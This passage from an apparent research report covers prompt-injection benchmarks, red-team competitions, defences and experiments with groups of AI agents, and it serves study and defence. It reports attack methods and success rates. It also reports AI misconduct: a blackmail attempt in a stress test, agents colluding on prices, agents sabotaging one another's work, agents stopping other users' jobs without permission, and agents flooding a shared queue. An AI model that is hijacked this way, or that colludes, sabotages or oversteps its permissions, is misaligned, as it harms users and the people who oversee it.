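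There is little evidence for this. Hammond and colleagues call their own discussion speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on language models. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, say that such unexpected properties have already appeared. One of their examples is a stress test in which Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail, but that test involved a single agent, so it isn't evidence about groups. Their other examples, which include populations of models that settled on shared conventions, are more relevant but fall far short of general intelligence.

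A group with the right skills must also coordinate its members. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which makes 45 pairs for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Suppose each agent adds $10 of value and each pair costs 50 cents to coordinate. The twenty-first agent then adds no net value, and a group of 41 has a net value of zero. Routing everything through one coordinator needs only n − 1 links, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck.

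Experiments have found such problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning in which each step depends on the last. Where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding others tended to make results worse. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents building web applications. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose. This is a measure of expense, and a company may be willing to pay more for a better result.

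Tomašev and colleagues reply that agents have advantages over human organisations. They exchange information quickly, one coordinator can deal with every member directly, and the members may be copies of the same model, which makes them less likely to work against each other. But the last point fits poorly with the rest of the hypothesis, because copies of one model have much the same skills and make much the same mistakes. A better reply is that Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each team the same computing budget as the single agent it competed with, whereas each additional agent on the open internet brings its own.

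Tomašev and colleagues propose testing whether networks of agents, across many fields, routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone. For a fair comparison, the best single member would need the same tools and total computing power as the network. Otherwise, a network of twenty agents might succeed only because it had twenty tries.

### A fictional cascade

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), a Bloomberg column by the journalist Gideon Lichfield, describes a hypothetical disaster in July 2028 that begins with a minor bug at a company that manages internet traffic. Its customers' agents automatically rent servers from other cloud firms. Those firms' agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents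 at the power utilities impose blackouts. Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances, while millions of small investors' agents trade on the chaos until the markets shut down.

Nobody in the story attacks anything, and each agent does its job. Things go wrong because many agents respond to the same event in the same way, and each response sets off another. Lichfield says the story is fiction. It is useful for working out what to look for, but it is not evidence that such a cascade is likely. A vivid chain of events also tends to seem more probable than it is. If the story needed five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen about 3% of the time.

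There is one real precedent for part of Lichfield's scenario, the flash crash of May 2010. According to the SIPRI essay, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped bring down the American stock market within minutes, at a cost of about $1 trillion. Prices recovered most of the fall the same afternoon. The crash shows that automated systems can amplify a disturbance within one market. Lichfield's scenario depends on disturbances also spreading to systems such as power grids or roads, which did not happen in 2010.

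Ordinary outages offer a way to check this. When a large cloud provider fails, its competitors could report how much of the sudden extra demand came from software that switched providers automatically, and whether their defences wrongly flagged it as an attack.

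## Tests of single agents reading hostile pages

Whether hijacking can spread among agents depends partly on q, the chance that a hostile message hijacks an agent that receives it. Researchers have measured something close to q by giving hostile text to one agent at a time and recording what it does. These tests don't include other agents, but they provide actual rates for recent models and some idea of how well defences work and what drawbacks they have.

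### How a test works

Many of these tests follow the design of Debenedetti and colleagues' *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated workplace for agents. The researchers give an agent an ordinary job, such as summarising the user's unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. One of the emails contains planted instructions to do something else, such as send the user's calendar to an outside server. The agent uses its usual tools, and its actions change the simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and bookings.

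Afterwards, an ordinary program checks whether the agent sent out the calendar or moved any money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this is more reliable than having a language model judge the result. It also describes a useful control, in which the researchers present the forbidden action to the agent as an open request from the user. If the agent can't do it even then, its failure under attack doesn't show that it resisted.

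AgentDojo began with 97 jobs and 629 security test cases, set in an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging platform Slack. By 2026 it offered more than 900 combinations of a job and an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues described the attacks they first tried as relatively simple, so a good score on those is weak evidence that an agent would resist a determined attacker.

The attack success rate needs to be reported alongside a score for useful work, because an agent that did nothing would never obey an injection. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses a second model to check each action before an agent's tools carry it out, therefore reports both. It also uses a newer test, AgentDyn, in which some of the instructions from third parties are helpful. For example, a shop's page might explain that buyers have to pick a size before they can pay. A defence that made the agent ignore every instruction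 on a page would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but the agent would fail tasks that depend on those instructions.

### What people managed in competitions

A fixed set of attack texts can measure resistance only to those texts. In public competitions, people keep rewriting an attack until it works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest of these competitions, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Every model repeatedly broke its rules on every kind of forbidden behaviour the organisers targeted.

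Participants could attack directly, by typing to the agent, or indirectly, through text the agent fetched. Indirect attacks breached confidentiality in 29.8% of sessions, against 7.8% for direct attacks, and produced prohibited content in 15.9%, against 4.8%. (A session can contain several attempts, which is why these rates are higher than 3.4%.) An attacker on the open web can usually only write the page, so the indirect rates are the relevant ones.

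With ten queries, the attacks from the competition reached a success rate close to 100% against most models. They also worked on models that had not taken part.

A later competition tested only indirect injection. In Dziemian and colleagues' *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers across 37 forbidden behaviours and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it, so the successes amount to 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those without it, so the results may differ from those in normal use.

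The number of successes also overstates how many different weaknesses people found. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts, which catches only exact copies, so an attack counted as new if a participant changed one word of someone else's. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research on red teams, the people a developer pays to attack its own system. When a red team finds more attacks, most may be repeats of one attack, and training agents on more of them made the agents easier to hijack. One possible explanation is that a model trained on many versions of the same attack learns to recognise little else.

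### The developers' own figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. It reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks in its competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, it was 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% with fifteen.

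Other developers' models did much worse. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests and tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection.

Scores depend heavily on the version of the test. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate after fifteen attempts as 2.0%. By September, the same model's rate was 4.8%, because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, among other changes. A buyer who compared one model's July score with another's September score would learn very little.

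Anthropic also used a tougher attacking program, Shade, which Gray Swan trains to get better at prompt injection. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and making 200 attempts may expose them. The browser test instead used attacks that had already worked on an older model, Opus 4.7, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios.

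| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

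Attacks on the same model thus succeeded 0.1% or 57% of the time, depending on the attacker and the agent's task. The 0.1% figure comes from attacks written for other models, and the 57% figure comes from an attacker with advantages that few criminals will have.

Anthropic runs a separate filter to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, and when the filter flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the original coding test, and every successful attack came through it, so the filter had made hijacking easier. The stronger Shade also failed all 2,826 times that Fable 5.1 itself answered. These failures don't prove that Fable 5.1 would resist attacks without the filter, though, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests before Fable 5.1 could answer them.

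Agents that operate a computer screen have become much better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reports that in February a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in this setting, and that the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so they are probably the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If so, the comparable figure for Fable 5.1 in September was 2 of 14.

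Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. A model's resistance to hijacking can improve while its resistance to misuse gets worse.

There is less detail for OpenAI's models. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which would mean about one failure in 35 on the indirect test. The indirect figure seems to be the share of test cases passed. That doesn't measure how a persistent attacker would fare, so it can't be compared with Gray Swan's figures.

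*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, and says no other known benchmark has done this. The company gains customers if models look vulnerable, as Anthropic does if its own models look safe. Even so, finding no successful attacks on a model in one test doesn't rule out successful attacks in another.

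### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (p), an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers that to 18%, but 693 attempts are then enough for an even chance. The attacker can offset a fivefold improvement in the model by making five times as many attempts, which is easy if they cost almost nothing.

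The attempts can target different agents. Someone who posts one hostile comment on a busy page makes an attempt on every agent that reads it. If p is 0.1%, a million readings would produce about 1,000 hijacked agents on average, but as with other correlated failures, the actual number could be far higher or zero.

The formula is inaccurate when some targets are harder to hijack than others. Suppose that half of all agents fall for an attack 1% of the time and the other half never do. The average p is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts on each agent only 43% of them will be hijacked. Anthropic's coding results are a real example. If 9.26% of attempts had succeeded in every scenario, a given scenario would have had about a four in a billion chance of withstanding 200 attempts. Nine of the 40 did, because that attacker had almost no chance of succeeding in some scenarios but succeeded repeatedly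 in others.

If an attacker learns from each failure, p rises from one attempt to the next and the formula gives too low a figure. Shade learns this way while Gray Swan is training it. The defender can also learn from failed attempts, since an operator who notices a burst of odd failures can shut the agent off before the remaining attempts happen.

A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In June, the programmer Simon Willison commented on a case in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepted that the training developers now give their models makes attacks much harder, but pointed out that the failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail (Willison, 2026). Even for attackers of the same skill, 6,000 independent failures only make it likely that the chance of success per attempt is below about one in 2,000.

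Anthropic's browser test, in which no attacks succeeded, has the same limitation. If its 1,100 attempts were independent, they would put the attack success rate below about 0.3%. But the test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario are hardly independent. With 110 scenarios as the sample size, the share of scenarios in which an attack can succeed might still be nearly 3%.

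### Hazards that the scores leave out

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, covers more than injected commands. It defines an agent trap as hostile content in a web page or other digital resource, made to exploit an agent that interacts with it, according to Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026). The researchers sort traps by the part of the agent's work they affect, and VPNCentral's *Google DeepMind paper warns AI agents can be hijacked* lists six classes.

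Content injection affects what the agent takes in, for example through text that a human visitor would not see. Semantic manipulation affects its reasoning by slanting the material so that the agent reaches the conclusion the attacker wants without being given an instruction. Cognitive-state traps corrupt its memory, so something false that it reads can disrupt a task days later. Behavioural-control traps get it to take a harmful action.

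The other two classes are systemic traps, which exploit the way many agents react to one another, and human-in-the-loop traps, which target the person supervising the agent. That person might approve a harmful step because the agent has presented it as routine.

Tests like AgentDojo mainly cover content injection and behavioural control, where a program can check whether the agent took a forbidden action. Semantic manipulation is much harder to score. If a slanted review leads an agent to book the worse of two hotels, the agent has broken no rule and might have chosen that hotel anyway.

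In an X post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin wrote that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". A proof of concept shows that an attack can succeed, but not how often it would, and most of the six classes have no samples close in size to those for injection.

Products can also have weaknesses outside the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes findings that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, on subjects ranging from a browser assistant to poisoned memory. One of the teams, from the company Manifold Security, found that any other extension in the same browser could trigger some of the built-in tasks of Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. This could put the user's email, documents and calendar into the model's input without the user asking for anything.

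The assistant's software failed to make sure that the request came from the user, which is an ordinary software error that programmers know how to fix. Strictly speaking, this was not prompt injection, because the assistant was carrying out its own standard tasks. Better training of the model would not have helped, and a benchmark of hostile web pages would not have found the fault. Manifold rated its severity as high, and as critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking them.

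### Training, filters and confirmation

Developers can train a model on examples of injected text, rewarding it when it continues the user's task. On the version of Gray Swan's test that Anthropic used in July, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. Training probably accounts for much of that drop, but the two models differ in other ways. The research that Zorz reports suggests that more training examples don't automatically help.

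A filter is a separate program that inspects text before the model reads it, or actions before they are carried out. Anthropic uses "probes" to check the results that tools return and flag anything resembling an injected instruction. It also has a setting called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks actions that look dangerous.

In the coding tests, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, from 9.26% to 2.05% for the original attacker and from 56.87% to 12.80% for the stronger one. But the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes, so the probes mostly delayed an attacker with 200 attempts. They may help more outside the laboratory, where each failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice the attack.

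Auto mode did better in the browser test, where the attack success rate fell from 2.64% to zero. But those attacks had been written for an older model, and the attackers could not adjust them to auto mode. In an earlier test of Anthropic's browser agent, the attacking program combined many known techniques and adapted as it went. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a success rate of 1% in that test and treats it as a meaningful risk. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that published defences have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them.

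Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an injection worded like a normal user request may get past the input filter and then lead to a normal-looking action that the output check also misses. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two layers' misses, 3.7% would get through.

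Filters also stop some harmless work, which makes agents less useful. Anthropic acknowledges that its filter against cyber misuse still blocks some harmless requests. It publishes no comparable figure for how many ordinary tasks the injection probes interrupt, so we can't tell how much usefulness users lose in return for the lower attack success rates.

Asking the user to confirm important steps can stop an attack that has got past both the model and the filters. Manifold rated the same fault as more severe for users who had turned confirmation off. Confirmation works best for rare, easily understood actions such as a payment. If an agent asks for approval fifty times a day, its user will probably stop reading the requests. The user also relies on what the agent displays, which may come from a model the attacker already controls.

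### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A different approach is to accept that the model may be fooled and design the system to limit the harm. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on a rule for this in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to the payment tool, because nobody would give a stranger that access.

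The best-known design of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns specific pieces of information, such as a date or an address. Conventional software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a set of rules before every action. For example, a rule might prevent a private document from being sent to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

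An injected instruction can change the second model's output, but it can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent with no such protection. Many companies would surely accept that loss for an agent that can make payments, though perhaps not for one that only looks up information.

The guarantee does not stop false information, such as a wrong price, from getting through. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. The design suits jobs that the first model can plan in advance, but some jobs require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A traveller's agent, for example, may learn from a web page that the airline has moved to another terminal or that the booking needs an extra form. AgentDyn, with its helpful third-party instructions, includes this kind of work, which makes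 it a harder test for such designs than AgentDojo.

Microsoft's related design, FIDES, uses the origin of information to control where it can go. PYMNTS lists it alongside weaker Microsoft measures, such as marking untrusted text. Unlike marking, FIDES enforces its limits in conventional software, as CaMeL does.

### A permanent flaw or a manageable risk

David C argues that prompt injection, unlike the older SQL injection, may never be fully fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers solved this with queries that mark the field as data, so the database can't run its contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text.

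He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the attacker and uses it on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that a model stays confusable and that its operator can only make an attack less likely or less damaging. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

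The low rates of 2026 weaken the practical conclusion that some people draw from David C's argument, that agents can't safely read the open web at all. They don't refute the argument itself, since he never claimed that models could not improve. Human employees also confuse instructions from their boss with instructions from a fraudster, and companies manage that risk by limiting what each employee can pay out and requiring a second signature for large sums. David C recommends similar controls for agents, with hard limits on what the system can do and logs that would show an attacker's early failed attempts. Where an operator can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

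Willison advises against any system in which an injection could cause damage that can't be undone. This seems the most useful test for a single operator. A hijacked agent that produces a bad summary wastes someone's time, but it could do so a hundred times without ruining anyone, whereas a single bad bank transfer could be ruinous.

The comparison with employees fails when there are many agents. A fraudster who has fooled one accountant still has to fool the next, but an attack that hijacks one copy of a model is likely to work on many others. A risk can also be tolerable for each operator but large in total. Suppose an agent reads ten hostile pages a year and each has a 0.01% chance of hijacking it. Its operator can expect one hijacking in a thousand years and might reasonably spend nothing more on protection, but ten million such agents would be hijacked about 10,000 times a year.

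## Experiments with groups of agents

Agents that perform well alone can still do badly together, for instance by fixing prices, wasting a shared budget or repeating a rumour. Researchers have tested this by putting two to several hundred agents in the same market, office or forum. The most informative experiments run the same task with one agent and with several, because a model that makes a mistake in a group might have made the same mistake alone.

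### Agents that buy from agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers wanted a meal from a Mexican restaurant or, in a second set of tests, a job done by a contractor. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating. It could then search, question businesses and pay for one of their offers. Its score was

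VF − P

where F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't, P is the price, and V is what a suitable purchase was worth to the customer, set at twice the average price. If a meal costs $10 on average, buying a suitable one for $10 scores 10, and buying an unsuitable one for $10 scores −10.

When the agents received the three best-matching businesses automatically, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 lowered the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how long the list was.

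Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1, the least biased, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This bias is harmless if the offers are equally good, but an agent that never waits will miss a better offer that arrives a moment later. Businesses will then gain more from answering quickly than from cutting their prices.

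Some businesses also tried to manipulate the buyers with false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune. When the buyer was GPT-4o or one of two smaller open models, injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, but the strongest injection won the dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments.

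Most of these are faults of individual agents and could appear outside a market. A lone agent with three offers in its inbox could also prefer the first. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had one buyer bargain with one seller over coffee beans. When GPT-5 played both sides, neither side lost money in 1,000 rounds. The researchers then gave the buyer about 30,000 strange bargaining tactics generated from Wikipedia articles, such as appeals to treaties that don't exist. Against these tactics, GPT-5 sold at a loss 0.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.2% and the small model Qwen3-4B 17.1%.

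In a real market, some sellers would also notice these weaknesses and adapt to them. Bansal and colleagues did not study this, because their agents did not learn from earlier rounds. Their models all date from 2025 or earlier.

*BazaarBench* (2026) is better suited to measuring how a model affects a whole market. Its 100 agents trade goods over several simulated days. The researchers save the market partway through, switch 20 of the agents to a different model, and let trading continue with the other 80 unchanged. Every version starts from the same saved market, so a large difference between versions probably comes from the new model. But the researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

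### Agents that fix prices

Collusion is one effect that does need a group. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost for every seller, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

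Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The first clearly is, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because honest competitors selling identical goods also tend to reach the same price. The test for collusion is whether that price stays well above cost.

Large numbers might make price-fixing harder. Suppose n sellers share the profit equally at an agreed price. A seller who undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If each seller values next round's profit at δ times this round's, keeping to the agreement pays only if

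δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers, 0.875 with eight and about 0.997 with 300. With 300, the sellers would have to care almost as much about the next round as about this one. This assumes that each agent works out its own advantage separately. Copies of one model may all arrive at the same high price without making that calculation, in which case adding sellers would offer less protection.

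### A market for real belongings

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees had agents trade belongings on their behalf. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting their users. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

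Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the deals from only one. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the models were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence about what a weaker agent costs its user. Participants with Opus made about two more deals than those with Haiku. For items that sold in more than one version, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

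The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus. If they had all chosen at random, the split would have been at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Unnoticed losses of two or three dollars would never show up in complaints or fraud statistics. The experiment does not show how often such losses would occur among strangers, because the participants were volunteers who worked together and had little reason to cheat. Anthropic also benefits from the finding that its more expensive model gets better deals. The disadvantage arose between one buyer and one seller, so it provides little evidence about large groups of agents.

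### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) directly compared groups of agents with single agents. In each scenario, several people wanted something from the same limited resource, and either one agent served them all or each person had their own agent, running on the same model. The experiments covered 77 scenarios and used up to five recent models, with most scenarios run 20 times for each arrangement.

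The experiments used four settings: researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing, programmers tried to get fixes into a shared project before a deadline, urgent patients phoned a fully booked clinic, and groups of people placed a joint order or booking. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three. The clinic result is the share of urgent patients seen in time without leaving a displaced patient with no appointment, and the other two are shares of the best possible outcome.

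| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Fixes before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts given in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% |

When the agents sharing the computing budget could not exchange messages, they reached only 7% of the best outcome. They spent some of the budget on jobs that never finished, but many of them did nothing at all, unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who ruined their pasture by all using it. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in groups of four and 10% in groups of sixteen, which is on average fewer than three active agents in each small group and fewer than two in each large one. The large groups had different scenarios, however, so size may not explain the whole drop.

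GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The group's total score was usually higher in runs with such interference, although users whose jobs were stopped would be unlikely to consider that good coordination.

Comparing a single agent with a group changes both the number of agents and whether all the information is in one place. The clinic tests help to separate these two effects. For GPT-5.6-sol, the gap between the single agent and the group was 4 points when each patient gave all the facts in one call and almost 36 points when the facts were spread over several calls, so most of its problem was missing information. Opus 5 had a gap of 12 to 14 points either way. When the facts were spread out, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed. Its agents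 often booked the urgent patient for a later day because they would not displace somebody's routine appointment.

In the group orders, one person in each group had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents failed for a simpler reason here. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent's model had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases.

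This suggests that blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages would help. Paliskara and colleagues tried this on orders that had previously gone wrong. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these orders, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without the block. Letting only one designated agent check out barely helped, raising the rate to 47.4%.

At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's group from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. The single agent apparently didn't get these instructions, so much of the gain may come from the instructions rather than better teamwork. The checkout rule is more promising for the open internet because a shop can impose it without needing every agent's user to cooperate.

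### Agents that make the same choice

Agents can also crowd one another out of a resource without communicating. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had a job to complete and one choice left, between option A, with room for six jobs, and option B, with room for two. When agents running on the model Sol could see a shared record of an earlier success, all nine chose A in all 24 trials, so six jobs were completed each time although there was room for eight.

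No agent had to influence another for this to happen. The paper attributes the average loss to the same model favouring the same answer whenever it gets the same input. A researcher could therefore have predicted this correlated failure by asking a single agent the same question many times and calculating the combined effect of nine such answers.

The researchers also gave each agent a private random number and told those with a number below 0.22 to choose B. If those agents all did so and the rest chose A, the random split would let the group complete about 7.4 jobs on average. The agents would not need to negotiate, which is useful when they belong to strangers.

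Anthropic found a more extreme case of crowding when it asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117. This behavior is much closer to Hardin's overgrazed pasture than that of the inactive agents. A site can limit it on its own by capping how often each agent may send requests.

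In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began shutting down one another's work. In most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended up locking the others out or the conflict was never resolved. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had forced the others out. Whoever gave the agents conflicting orders is partly to blame for the conflict.

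### When nobody checks the whole

Agents that share a goal can also fail together. In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others were present. They called this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of agents that all ran on the same Claude model.

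A single agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the job among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445.

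The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, five with Opus 4.1, and one with Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model that works safely in a team on one task may therefore not do so on another.

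Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. To find out why, the researchers had another model read the records of each run and check whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, or tried to fix it. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

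This is consistent with every programmer attending to their own part and nobody looking after the whole, but it doesn't prove that this was the cause. The model that labelled the records was given the outcome of each run, which may have affected its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

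The remedies are a better test of the explanation, because the researchers changed one thing about the team and measured the result. Having the agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, usually helped. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written statement from the manager of the safety requirements, and raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points above an ordinary team's.

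This is useful for a company that runs its own team of agents. It would be much harder to apply to a thousand agents belonging to different people, because nobody could appoint the safety lead or give it power over the other agents' work.

### How messages and rumours spread

Two simulations from 2024 were the first to show that hostile instructions could pass from agent to agent. In *Agent Smith*, an infection that began with one agent reached almost all of a simulated population of up to a million. *Prompt Infection* found that instructions could copy themselves through smaller groups of cooperating agents. In both simulations, the researchers used models that are now old and decided which agents would meet.

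Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a real person, had been posting, messaging and trading for weeks. The agents ran on several models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. Unlike on Moltbook, the organisers could see what each agent had done and for whom.

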